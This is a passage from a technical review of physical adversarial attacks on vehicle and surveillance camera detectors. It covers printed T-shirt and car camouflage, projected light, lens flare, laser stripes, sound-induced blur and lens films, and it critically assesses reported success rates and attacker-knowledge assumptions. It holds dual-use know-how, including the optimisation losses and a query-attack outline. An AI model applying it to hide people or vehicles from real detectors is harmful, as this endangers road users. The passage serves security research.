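The training videos contained 2,003 frames from four scenes. To test the finished patterns physically, the researchers printed them on white T-shirts and filmed 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them wearing one of the shirts. Both detectors ignored detections below 70% confidence. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack succeeded.

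| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLO v2, digital test | YOLO v2, real shirt | Faster R-CNN, real shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch by the method of Thys and colleagues | 24% | 18% | 14% |
| New pattern without the wrinkle model | 48% | 37% | 26% |
| New pattern with the wrinkle model | 74% | 57% | 47% |

In the digital test, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the person in ordinary clothes. Frames too poor for any detection therefore did not count as successes. The comparison with the older patch is reasonably fair, because Xu and colleagues recomputed that patch on their training videos and at the same size as their own.

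The shirt worked against YOLO v2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It still reached 59% in videos of people and places not used in training. Success fell to 32% when the wearer sat, because sitting hides part of the print. A separate trial at a busy crossroads gave 54%. In digital tests, patterns computed for one detector worked against the other only 10% to 13% of the time, much less often than the camouflage of Huang and colleagues did.

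Distance is the main obstacle to using the shirt against a car. The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres and within 20 degrees of straight ahead, but beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. At 30 mph a car covers 7 metres in about half a second. A driving system would normally have detected the pedestrian long before the car came that close, and its tracker could compensate for many of the later missed detections. Xu and colleagues were mainly concerned with surveillance cameras, for which a few metres is a more realistic distance. A larger print might work from further away, but the width of the wearer's chest limits its size.

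Wu and colleagues' *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2020) also puts computed patterns on clothes. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), the pattern lowers a two-stage detector's score for the presence of any object and a one-stage detector's score for "person".

Printed colours do not work against thermal cameras, which record heat. Zhu and colleagues (2021) therefore used small light bulbs, which are warm and appear as bright spots in a thermal image. The attacker arranges the bulbs on a board in front of the body so that the spots form an adversarial pattern. Cars with thermal cameras use them mostly to find pedestrians at night, so pedestrian detection is a sensible target, but a person has to carry the board and its power supply.

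The studies without detailed results above differ mainly in what the attacker changes and how realistic the test object was.

| Study | What the attacker changes | How the attacker finds the change | Test object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Colours of the car body | Clone of simulator and detector | Rendered car |
| Xiao and colleagues, *MeshAdv* | Mainly the object's shape | Differentiable renderer | Rendered object |
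| *CCA* | Coarse grid of colours on the car | Search in a simulator | Rendered car |
| Hamdi and colleagues, *SADA* | Scene settings such as camera angle | Search over the settings | Rendered scene |
| *Dual Attention Suppression* | Colours of the car body | Shifting the network's attention | Rendered and toy cars |
| Wu and colleagues, *Making an Invisibility Cloak* | Print on clothing | Lowering object or "person" scores | Real people |
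| Zhu and colleagues | Warm bulbs on a board | Optimised arrangement of bright spots | Real people |

### Hiding a car from several cameras at once

All of these attacks targeted detectors that process one image at a time. Many newer driving systems combine the images from all the cameras around the car into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. Each square of the map holds a list of numbers, called features, that the network extracts from the images. Later parts of the network use the map to place 3D boxes around other vehicles.

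Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, computed a camouflage against a 3D perception system that uses six cameras. The cameras may show the same vehicle from different positions, so the renderer has to draw the pattern consistently in every image. The program converts each camera's position on the victim's car into a position relative to the camouflaged car, and can then render all six views from one 3D model.

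Their attack loss doesn't use the detector's scores. The researchers rendered every scene twice, once with the camouflaged car and once with no car there, and compared the two maps *B*:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \text{mean}\big(\,|B_{\text{with car}} - B_{\text{without car}}| \cdot M\,\big)$$

The mask *M* keeps only the part of the map around the car's true position, and the mean covers only that part. As the loss falls, the features there become more like those of an empty road. Without the mask, the camouflage had almost no effect, because the car takes up about 3% of the map and the differences elsewhere outweighed the useful signal.

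Lyu and colleagues computed the pattern for an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA driving simulator, using 2,500 scenes and full access to the largest version of the BEVFormer detector. They tested the pattern on 500 other scenes. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, with the best result of any earlier pattern in the comparison in the middle column.

| Version of BEVFormer | Ordinary paint | Best earlier pattern | New camouflage |
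|---|---|---|---|
| Base (white-box) | 0.618 | 0.559 | 0.191 |
| Small | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| Base, also trained to segment | 0.750 | 0.634 | 0.329 |
| Small, also trained to segment | 0.634 | 0.523 | 0.331 |

The comparison is less fair to the earlier patterns than it looks, because five of the six were designed for single-image detectors and Lyu and colleagues applied them as published, without recomputing them for the new task. The results show that camouflage made for single-image detectors loses much of its effect against a multi-camera system, but they do not show how well the earlier methods would work if adapted. All the detectors in the table are also versions of BEVFormer, so the last four rows test transfer only between closely related models.

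The experiment gives an unusually clear measure of the rendering gap. BEVFormer was trained on photographs of real streets, and its base version scored only 0.309 in CARLA on the car with ordinary paint. Lyu and colleagues trained it further on 500 simulated scenes, which doubled the score to the 0.618 in the table. The camouflage also worked on the base version, reducing its score from 0.309 to 0.080. Neither version is a good guide to how the detector would perform on a road, because the base version already does badly on simulated images and the adapted version is no longer quite the detector that a car would use.

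Researchers covered a full-size Audi with a new printed camouflage and photographed it with six cameras on a test platform. They collected 150 samples each for ordinary paint, the new camouflage and *CNCA*, an earlier pattern from the same group. Of the cars detected with ordinary paint, the new camouflage hid 50% from the base version of BEVFormer and 47% from the small one. Against two versions of BEVDet, a detector with a different design, it hid 64% and 42%. *CNCA* hid between 29% and 43%.

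These are probably the most relevant results in this group for current multi-camera systems, but two details make them hard to interpret. A car counted as hidden if the intersection over union between the predicted box and the true one was below 0.5, so some "hidden" cars may have been detected with a slightly misplaced box, and a driving system might still have braked for them. The tests also included no car with an ordinary colourful wrap. Since *CNCA* had some success against detectors it wasn't designed for, any busy full-body pattern missing from the training data could produce part of the same effect.

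The attack's strength varied with distance even when the camouflage covered the whole car. In a further simulated test with 40 scenes for each combination of distance and angle, the average precision at an angle of 180 degrees was 0.001 at 40 metres, where the camouflage hid the car almost completely, and 0.641 at 15 metres, where it apparently had no effect. An approaching car could therefore still detect the camouflaged vehicle from about 15 metres away, which is too late for a comfortable stop from 30 mph but may leave time for hard braking at lower speeds.

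## Laboratory tests with light, sound and film on the lens

An attacker can also change what the camera records without altering the sign or the car. Researchers have done this by projecting light onto a sign, shining light into the lens, disturbing the camera with sound and sticking film over the lens.

The crudest light attack is to blind the camera. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a test in which a short laser burst almost completely blinded a Mobileye driver-assistance camera. Blinding can hide everything in view, but software can easily detect it because the whole image changes at once. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) notes that the effect of blinding depends on the ambient light, the light source and the distance. The same factors limit subtler light attacks, which try to mislead the detector while leaving most of the image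 usable.

### Light projected on a sign

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) hid a stop sign from object detectors by projecting a computed pattern onto it. Other researchers have tested production cars with projections of recognisable objects, but this pattern only has to confuse the detector. It disappears when the attacker switches off the projector, so they could target one car and leave no trace.

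A projector can only add light, and the paint absorbs part of it. Most patterns on the red part of a stop sign therefore appear as shades of red, while the white lettering can take on more blue. The attacker can produce fewer colours in brighter surroundings.

Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the usual printability penalty with a model of this effect. They filmed a real sign under a range of projected colours and trained a small neural network *P* to predict the colour that the camera would record:

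$$c_{\text{recorded}} \approx P(c_{\text{sign}}, c_{\text{projected}})$$

The program then optimised the projected image through this network, averaging over many simulated views of the sign on a roadside post. The reported error in the predicted colours was below 1% per colour channel.

For the main tests, the researchers filmed the sign in a lecture theatre with a phone, from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. They varied the room lighting, measured in lux (a unit for the amount of light falling on a surface). The table shows how often each detector missed the sign when the researchers had used that same detector to compute the pattern.

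| Ambient light | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% |

Lovisotto and colleagues put ambient light at about 400 lux at sunrise or sunset on a clear day and about 18,000 lux on a sunny day. Even their brightest test was much darker than an ordinary road in daylight, and the attack had mostly stopped working at that light level.

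Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone. It was also up to 14 times slower than YOLO v3, which is a drawback in a car. At 120 lux, patterns computed on Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 98.7% of frames, and patterns computed on YOLO v3 hid it from Mask R-CNN in 73.4%. At 300 lux, these figures fell to 32.0% and 3.6%. Google's commercial image-recognition service missed the sign in every frame tested at 120 lux, with patterns computed on either detector. This test used only frames from within 6 metres because the service missed most of the unaltered signs beyond that distance.

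The researchers then drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h on a private road shortly before sunset, when the ambient light was again about 120 lux. Both detectors missed the sign in more than 77% of frames between 18 metres and about 7 metres, where it left the picture. The researchers used the patterns from the indoor tests unchanged, so the laboratory results carried over fairly well to a road with similar light.

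These measurements began inside the 26-metre braking distance for 30 mph, so they don't show whether the projection would work early enough at that speed. The projector also stood only 2 metres from the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that other projectors could work from 7.5 or 13 metres, but did not test them. Dipped headlights made little difference on the drive, though the researchers expected full-beam headlights to weaken the pattern.

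### Lens flare and infrared light

In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) used lens flare to put the pattern into the camera image. When a bright light shines into a lens, a small part of it bounces between the pieces of glass and reaches the sensor in the wrong place, creating a coloured patch called a ghost. If the light comes from a projector, the ghost can contain a picture. The ghost appears in a different part of the image from its source, so an attacker can place it over a stop sign without blocking the camera's view of the sign.

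The camera's automatic exposure can strengthen the attack. It reacts to the extra light by darkening the image, which dims the real sign more than the ghost. In simplified form, Man and colleagues modelled the recorded image *y* as

$$y = \frac{E}{E + I}\,(x + g)$$

Here *x* is the scene without the attack, *g* is the ghost after the projector and camera have distorted its colours, *E* is the ambient light and *I* is the projector light that reaches the camera. At noon *E* is much larger than *I*, so the fraction is close to one. The real sign keeps its normal brightness, and the ghost is too faint to matter.

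These experiments directly measured the gap between modelled and real images. In the first version of the attack, Man and colleagues shrank an ordinary picture of a sign to fit the ghost, without using any knowledge of the model they were attacking. They added the picture to stored images and then projected it into a real camera. The table shows how often a traffic-sign classifier reported the sign they had chosen.

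| Distance | Appearing, stored images | Appearing, real camera | Altering, stored images | Altering, real camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 98% | 41% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 m | 98% | 36% | 88% | 33% |
| 3 m | 80% | 34% | 67% | 34% |
| 4 m | 36% | 15% | 28% | 10% |
| 5 m | 14% | 10% | 13% | 0% |

At 1 metre, the attack succeeded less than half as often with the real camera as on stored images. The ghost also contains a smaller part of the projected picture as the distance grows. At 5 metres, only a 2-by-2 grid of coloured blocks remained, and the attack rarely worked even on stored images.

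In the second version, the researchers computed the pattern with full access to the classifier and included their model of the projector and camera. The appearing attack then succeeded every time on modelled images at all five distances, and its success with the real camera fell only slightly as the distance grew. The altering attack did less well from 3 metres onwards because the real sign still showed through the ghost. The second version did much better than the first, but these results don't show how much of the improvement came from access to the classifier and how much from the model of the projector and camera.

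Man and colleagues also tried the altering attack outdoors, with the camera on the bonnet of a car at a junction and the projector about 4 metres away. It never worked at noon, but it succeeded in 51% of attempts at dusk and 43% at night, about 30 percentage points less than in the laboratory at the same distance. Success varied widely between signs, and turning a stop sign into a yield sign worked every time at dusk and at night.

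Nearly all of these results are for classifiers, which received an image already cropped to the area of the ghost. The main evidence that the attack also works on a detector is an example in which YOLO v3 detected a projected stop sign. This shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it would occur.

Attackers can shine near-infrared light at a camera without anyone nearby noticing, because many cameras record it but people can't see it. Shen and colleagues give *I Can See the Light* (2021) as the example in their catalogue. Whether such an attack works depends on how much infrared light the camera's filter lets through. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* describes a 2016 experiment in which infrared LEDs failed to blind a camera because of its filter, but ordinary LEDs and a laser succeeded.

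Researchers have continued to develop infrared attacks. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) presents a method for targeted and untargeted attacks. The researchers reported their findings to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the chip maker OnSemi but tested only open-source models, so the disclosure isn't evidence that those companies' products are vulnerable. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) criticises earlier infrared attacks for relying on fixed patterns or continuous light, often from powerful lasers. It introduces a display for attacking traffic-sign classifiers with infrared patterns that the attacker can change remotely.

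### Stripes from a flickering light

Most modern cameras have a rolling shutter, which records the image row by row instead of all at once. A brief flash of light brightens only the rows being recorded at that moment, so a stripe appears across the image. Flickering LED lamps sometimes cause similar bands in indoor videos.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, used a flickering laser to cover the image with stripes. The number of rows in each stripe is approximately

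$$N \approx \frac{t_{\text{exposure}} + t_{\text{flash}}}{\Delta t}$$

where *t*<sub>exposure</sub> is the time for which each row collects light, *t*<sub>flash</sub> is the length of the flash and Δ*t* is the delay between one row and the next. The widths they measured on two real cameras closely matched the model.

The formula helps explain how ambient light affects the attack. In the dark, a camera exposes each row for much longer, so each flash spreads over many rows and the fine stripes merge into a broad band. In bright sunshine, the exposure is very short, so the sensor absorbs less laser light and the stripes are fainter. The attack therefore works best in moderate light, such as on a cloudy day.

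Köhler and colleagues produced stripes on all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tested. These were webcams, home and surveillance cameras and a phone, none designed for a car. An eighth camera, which exposed all its rows at once, did not show the stripes.

The published detection rates come from modelled images. The researchers recorded stripes in a dark enclosure and overlaid them on frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos, which produced about 7 million altered frames. They counted an object as hidden if no box in the altered frame had an intersection over union above 0.5 with the original box, so objects detected with misplaced boxes also counted as hidden.

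At the exposure one camera set automatically on a cloudy day, the strongest stripes hid up to 90% of objects from SSD, a fast one-stage detector, and up to 65% from Faster R-CNN. The paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 75%. Many narrow stripes hid more objects than a few wide ones covering the same area. Small objects were affected most, which makes the attack a particular problem for detecting distant signs.

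The overlays used real stripes but didn't model how the camera's automatic exposure and focus would react. The researchers found that most of their settings did not trigger these reactions, though they couldn't rule them out for other cameras. Without detection rates from live images of a road, we don't know how much the modelled and real results would differ.

The attacker also has little control over where the stripes fall. Köhler and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not see the camera's images, and so could not time the flashes to hit the rows containing a particular stop sign. An earlier rolling-shutter attack, *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), misled a classifier in scenes with a single object, but its attacker controlled the lighting in an enclosed space. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) later used stripes to attack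 traffic signs.

Stripe attacks are harder to detect than blinding attacks. In one comparison, a simple check for sudden changes between frames caught every blinding attack but only 6.6% of the stripe attacks.

### Sound that blurs the image

Some cameras use motion sensors to correct for shaking. When the sensor registers movement, the stabiliser shifts the image or part of the lens to compensate. Ji, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Poltergeist* (2021) that sound can make the sensor register movement when the camera is still. The stabiliser's unneeded correction then blurs the image.

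The usual way to model such a blur is to treat each point of light in the sharp image *x* as smeared over its neighbours:

$$x_{\text{blurred}} = k * x$$

The kernel *k*, also called the point spread function, gives the shape of the blur. The asterisk stands for convolution, which applies that blur to every point. A long, thin kernel imitates movement in one direction. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, the attack method uses the kernel to work out the strength and direction of the blur. Researchers can test different blurs on stored images before they try to produce them with sound.

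Blur removes the edges and small details that a detector uses to recognise an object. It can also smear separate shapes together, so the detector may misclassify the object as well as miss it. But the attacker can use only the blurs that the stabiliser can produce, which gives much less control than a patch does.

Poltergeist only works on cameras that have a stabiliser with a motion sensor. *Giving AI a Headache* (2026) does not need one, because it shakes the camera itself with low-frequency sound. In physical tests, the vibration blurred and distorted the image enough to make YOLO v11 less accurate. Low-frequency sound also travels further through air than the ultrasound used in earlier attacks.

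The paper describes the attack as stealthy and independent of the hardware, but the evidence for both claims is weak. Some of the sound is audible, so people may hear it. The experiments also used a single webcam model and a fixed sound source. A camera mounted firmly inside a car may vibrate differently, and the sound would have to compete with noise from the engine, tyres and wind.

### Coloured film on the lens

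A sticker on a lens is too close to be in focus, so a printed dot becomes a blurred, coloured spot in the image. *Adversarial camera stickers* used this effect to make a classifier label a keyboard as a computer mouse. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to object detectors, with a film meant to hide every stop sign but leave other objects detectable.

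They modelled the film by mixing its colour with the original image at each pixel:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,c$$

In this formula *c* is the colour of the film and α is its opacity, from 0 for clear to 1 for opaque. Each spot is densest at its centre and fades towards the edge. The program adjusted the spots' positions, sizes, shapes and colours to lower the detector's stop-sign score, with a penalty for changing its scores for other objects. The film can't move as the car approaches, so it has to work for signs anywhere in the image.

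On stored images, a film with eight spots reduced the average precision of YOLO v5 for stop signs from 95.2% to 52.7%. Average precision for the other classes was 82.7%. Zolfi and colleagues also tested the film on two other detectors without recomputing it. It reduced the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 94.3% to 54.5% and that of YOLO v2 from 81.5% to 57.4%.

For the physical test, the researchers printed the film, put it on a webcam and recorded a computer screen showing driving videos. They also tested random spots and plain coloured films. The table shows the share of objects that YOLO v5 detected without a film but missed with one.

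| Film | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed spots | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random spots | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan | 98.9% | 81.6% |

Random spots alone hid about a fifth of the stop signs, so the computed design accounts for roughly half of the 42.3%. As intended, the design hid few additional objects of other classes. The plain films hid more signs but made the camera nearly useless, which a car would be more likely to detect.

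The 42.3% is the share of signs missed in the physical test, whereas the digital result, a drop of 42.5 percentage points, is a fall in average precision. Zolfi and colleagues compare the two as if printing had made almost no difference, but the similarity of two different measures is weak evidence for that. The test also used a real film and camera, but with a flat screen instead of a real road. A screen can't reproduce the sun's glare, for example, or the full range of brightness in a street.

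In most scenes the detector found the stop sign late, which would leave the car little time to respond. Separately, Zolfi and colleagues put plain films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign, and a cyan film made the car display a red traffic light as green. These films did not use the computed pattern, so the demonstration shows that the car's software was sensitive to a strong colour cast, but not that the eight-spot design would work on it.

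In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead used small scratches that cause streaks when bright light hits them. The streaks made depth-estimation models place vehicles up to 32% too close or 36% too far away.

### Moving cars and different cameras

Lens-flare and rolling-shutter attacks have to keep light on the camera of a moving car, whereas Lovisotto's group could aim at a stationary sign. In a rolling-shutter attack, the light only has to reach the lens. A lens-flare attack requires more precision because the ghost has to stay over the chosen object, and the ghost moves whenever the light source changes position in the image.

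The longest distance in the GhostImage laboratory tests was 5 metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in less than 0.4 seconds. In that time, Shen and colleagues' pipeline would process about seven frames, and it needs four detections to start a track. Man and colleagues suggested that an attacker could reduce the relative movement by putting the projector in the vehicle ahead, but in their outdoor trial they placed it at the kerb.

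A film needs no aiming once it is in place, and it stays with the car. However, the attacker needs physical access to the camera, which Zolfi and colleagues suggested an attacker could get somewhere in the supply chain. The film affects only that car, and someone cleaning or inspecting the camera may find it.

Differences between cameras also matter more here than for printed signs. Man and colleagues repeated their appearing attack on a second camera with a simpler lens, without refitting their model. It succeeded 75% of the time at 1 metre, compared with 100% on the first camera, and 12.5% of the time at 4 metres. They could not switch on the second camera's automatic exposure, so the lens may not explain the whole difference. Projection onto a sign was less sensitive to the camera. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted their colour model with a webcam and then fooled detectors on video from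 a phone camera.

Köhler and colleagues accept that other cameras or a lidar may compensate for one camera under attack, but point out that the system has to identify which sensor is unreliable. If it relies on the wrong one, the extra sensors may not help.

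## What the attacker was assumed to know

Most of the success rates in the previous sections come from researchers who had a full copy of the detector they were attacking. Someone who wants to fool a particular model of car probably doesn't have one, and so has to get information out of the car's detector some other way, or compute the pattern on a different detector and hope it also works on the car's.

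### White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks

Shen and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker needs to know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the driving system, including the detector's weights and the camera's settings. With the weights, the attacker can use the gradient methods described earlier.

The gray-box attackers in the catalogue never have the detector's weights. Most can run the detector and read its confidence scores, and a few need details of the sensor.

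A black-box attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle. They can use a transfer attack, which is a pattern computed on a surrogate model, or an attack that doesn't depend on the model, such as covering the image with stripes.

The table gives the shares for all driving attacks in the catalogue and for the rows on camera object detection.

| Setting | All driving attacks (54 rows) | Camera object detection (22 rows) |
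|---|---|---|
| White-box | 36 (66.7%) | 13 (59%) |
| Gray-box | 13 (24.1%) | 6 (27%) |
| Black-box | 5 (9.3%) | 3 (14%) |

Some of the camera labels are inferred. If the one black-box attack that Shen and colleagues don't name targets camera detection, the white-box count falls to 12 and the black-box count rises to 4. Either way, more than half of the camera attacks required full access. All but one of the gray-box and black-box attacks in the catalogue date from its last two years, so researchers had only recently begun to work with less information.

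Other researchers define these terms differently. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) surveyed attacks on computer vision in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*. They call an attacker black-box if the attacker can query the model and see its outputs. They use "grey-box" only for an attacker with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture without its weights, or with access to similar training data. Liang and colleagues also classify querying a model for confidence scores as black-box. They use the same term for an attacker who trains a surrogate on part of the target's training data, which Guo and colleagues might call grey-box.

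Eight of the 13 gray-box rows describe attacks that need confidence scores but no sensor details. If these rows count as black-box, the black-box share rises from 9.3% to 24.1% and the gray-box share falls from 24.1% to 9.3%. Among the camera rows, black-box attacks increase from 3 to 7 and gray-box attacks fall from 6 to 2. A "black-box" success rate may therefore come from an attacker who read the target's scores many times while improving the pattern, or from one who had no contact with the target.

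### Querying a detector for its scores

An attacker who can run a detector but cannot see its weights can try different changes and keep those that lower the detector's scores. Each run is a query. *CAMOU* trained its clone network on such queries.

Liang and colleagues searched without a gradient from the target. The images they attacked have more than two million pixel values, far too many to test one by one, so they used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate patterns over many generations. In outline, it works as follows:

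1. Compute the first candidates on two detectors that the attacker holds. The two have different backbones (the part of a network that extracts features from the image).
2. Add each candidate to the image, query the target and grade the result. A good candidate makes correct detections lose their labels and keeps false detections in place.
3. Let weaker candidates take over features of stronger ones, and make random changes in small areas of the image.
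4. Repeat until a candidate is good enough or the queries run out.

Because of its first step, the method combines a transfer attack with a query attack. It needed about 1,000 fewer queries than the best earlier method.

Query attacks are hard to apply to a car. Liang and colleagues changed stored images, but each query with a real sign would require printing a new pattern and filming it. The driver also doesn't see the detector's confidence scores. At most, the dashboard shows which sign the car has recognised, and an attack that uses only labels has much less information to work with. Someone who can run a detector on their own computer usually has its weights too, so it's hard to think of a realistic attacker on a car who has only the scores. Online image-recognition services are a more natural target because they may return scores while keeping the model private.

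### Where one label covers two kinds of test

In some papers, the catalogue's "white-box" label fits the main experiment but leaves out the transfer tests on other detectors. Zhao and colleagues describe their attack as white-box and their tests on other detectors as preliminary. Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers and posters with full access to YOLO v2, then tried them on Faster R-CNN.

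*SLAP*, the projector attack, is labelled black-box, but its highest success rates, including 100% for YOLO v3, came from patterns computed on the same detector that the researchers then attacked. Patterns computed on a different detector did worse, especially in brighter light. The 100% figure is therefore a misleading guide to what an outsider could do.

*They See Me Rollin'* comes closer to a true black-box attack, since the stripes it produces don't depend on the detector. But their width depends on the camera's timing. If an attacker needs to know that timing to choose a good flicker, the attack is more like the ones Shen and colleagues call gray-box because they need sensor parameters. The gray-box label on *Dual Attention Suppression* is also hard to explain. The attack redirects the network's attention, which researchers normally calculate from the network's internals, though an attacker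 could calculate it from a surrogate network.

The small number of black-box rows understates how many groups tested transfer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used printed patches or posters to hide traffic signs or create false ones. Four of them demonstrated transfer to another model in the physical world.

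### Rebuilding three attacks and testing them on other detectors

Wang and colleagues used three of those four attacks to compute patterns meant to hide stop signs: RP2, the algorithm that Eykholt and colleagues used; the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, by Zhao and colleagues; and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They printed the patterns and tested them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres.

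The white-box tests used the detector from each original paper (YOLO v2, v3 and v5). The transfer tests used six others: YOLO v8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN with different backbones. The table shows the share of frames in which each attack hid the sign, averaged over distance.

| Attack | Transfer rate from the original paper | Rebuilt attack, original detector | Rebuilt attack, six other detectors |
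|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 42.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 87.1% | 38.9% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 89.8% | 47.5% | 35.7% |

The first column shows the original papers' figures, as summarized by Wang and colleagues. Compared with those figures, the transfer rate more than doubled for RP2, fell by about 7 percentage points for *Seeing isn't Believing* and fell by 54 points for *Fooling the Eyes*.

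RP2's starting figure is low partly because of which result Wang and colleagues chose. The figure matches the outdoor test of stickers on Faster R-CNN, the weakest of the four transfer results in Eykholt's paper. The poster's outdoor result, 40.2%, is close to the rebuilt attack's 42.6%.

RP2 also worked better at longer distances. Eykholt and colleagues filmed from no more than 9 metres away. In the new tests, the rebuilt attack hid the sign in about 34% of frames within 10 metres and in 61.3% at 20 to 25 metres. The longer range therefore explains roughly a third of the increase from 18.9% to 42.6%. The rest could come from the choice of detectors, their confidence thresholds or the patterns themselves.

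For *Seeing isn't Believing*, the change is small enough that the choice of detectors could explain it, since only Mask R-CNN appears in both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues report transfer rates of "up to" 90% indoors and 72% outdoors on SSD, RFCN and Mask R-CNN, so the 46.1% is presumably an average.

The drop for *Fooling the Eyes* is harder to explain, and poor transfer can't be the whole reason. When Wang and colleagues used the original paper's choice of detector and distances, their version hid the sign in 98.7% of frames, almost exactly the published figure. In the later tests, its success rate was only 47.5% against the same type of detector, and 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres. Something in the test conditions therefore weakened the attack even when the type of detector stayed the same. Distance alone probably doesn't explain this, because the original trials also went up to 30 metres.

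Rebuilding the attacks adds uncertainty because none of the three groups had published code. Wang and colleagues worked from the papers and consulted the original researchers. They suggest that the remaining differences came mostly from the settings used to generate the patterns and the real-world images used to make them robust. Their version of *Seeing isn't Believing* had a success rate of 84.5%, against 60.5% for the original in a comparable white-box test, whereas the earlier attempt by Shen and colleagues had not matched the original.

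The original transfer rates of the three attacks differ by 71 percentage points, but when one team tested all three on the same six detectors, the rates differed by only 7 points. Much of the original difference probably came from how each group tested its attack, so the original figures are a poor basis for deciding which attack transfers best.

### When a pattern works better on an unfamiliar detector

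On average, a pattern worked best on the detector it was made for, but not at every distance. The table compares two of the rebuilt attacks.

| Attack and distance | Original detector | Six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, 5–10 m | 10.0% | 32.0% |
| RP2, 25–30 m | 100% | 50.0% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, 0–5 m | 88.9% | 29.2% |
| *Fooling the Eyes*, 15–20 m | 3.1% | 34.0% |

The white-box results vary much more with distance than the transfer results, which average out the individual weak spots of six detectors. Some of those detectors may also miss unaltered signs more often than the original detector does. Wang and colleagues don't give the miss rates for an unaltered sign alongside the transfer rates, so we can't separate ordinary misses from successful attacks. This matters most beyond 20 metres, where the transfer rates are highest and ordinary detection is hardest.

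An average can also hide large differences between targets. For example, the untargeted *ShapeShifter* sign and the adversarial T-shirt mostly failed against detectors they weren't made for. Liang and colleagues found that attacks transfer more easily between detectors with the same type of backbone. Over 80% of the more than 40 detectors they examined used backbones from the ResNet family, so an attacker who picks a ResNet surrogate has a good chance of matching the backbone of a detector from the research literature. We don't know whether this is also true of detectors in production cars, because manufacturers keep their designs private.

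### Computing one patch on several detectors

If a pattern exploits a weakness that only one detector has, it won't work on others. An attacker can try to avoid this by computing the pattern on several detectors at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used this approach in a method called AdvAD. Leaving out the smoothness penalty, the program looks for the patch *p* that minimises a weighted sum:

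$$\min_{p} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, L_m(p)$$

Here *M* is the number of surrogate detectors, *L*ₘ is the attack loss on detector *m* and αₘ is that detector's weight. The loss combines the detector's confidence that objects are present with a term for their class, and it falls as the patch becomes more effective. During training, the program blanks out a random square of the patch so that the attack doesn't depend on one small area.

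The weights start equal and change after each step:

$$\alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - \eta\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{total}}}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

In this rule, η is a small step size. The derivative is *L*ₘ, so the detector with the largest loss has its weight reduced the most. Zhu and colleagues did this to stop one detector from dominating the optimisation. But a large loss means that the patch doesn't yet work well on that detector, so the rule puts less effort into the hardest target. The benefit was tiny, since removing the changing weights raised the detectors' mean average precision by at most 0.4 points.

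The final version uses YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN as surrogates, so SSD is the only detector in the main comparison that was not used in the optimisation. Zhu and colleagues also tried other combinations, so each detector's accuracy can be compared with and without it in the optimisation. The table shows mean average precision on MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

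| Detector under attack | Random-noise patch | Patch computed on the other two detectors | Patch computed on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v5 | 60.1 | 28.2 | 22.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.5 | 33.9 | 29.4 |
| SSD | 56.2 | 32.1 | 30.7 |

Leaving a detector out weakened the attack by only 1 to 5 points, and the patch still lowered accuracy by about 19 to 32 points compared with random noise. This is good evidence that the three detectors share weaknesses, but weaker evidence that computing on several detectors exposed them. AdvPatch, an earlier method that Zhu and colleagues ran on YOLO v5 alone, reduced SSD's accuracy to 37.5, compared with 32.1 for AdvAD. On a second collection of photographs, PASCAL VOC, the gap was 2.5 points. The comparison on Faster R-CNN looks similar but isn't a fair test of transfer, since AdvAD had access to that detector and AdvPatch didn't.

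These results are digital, with the patch pasted onto the centre of every object. They are measured in mean average precision, which can't be compared with the percentages of frames reported for stop signs. Zhu and colleagues also put patches on trucks in the CARLA simulator and filmed printed patches in real scenes. They report high success rates in the physical tests but give no figures, so we can't tell how much of the transfer remained after printing.

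### Whether white-box tests are too pessimistic

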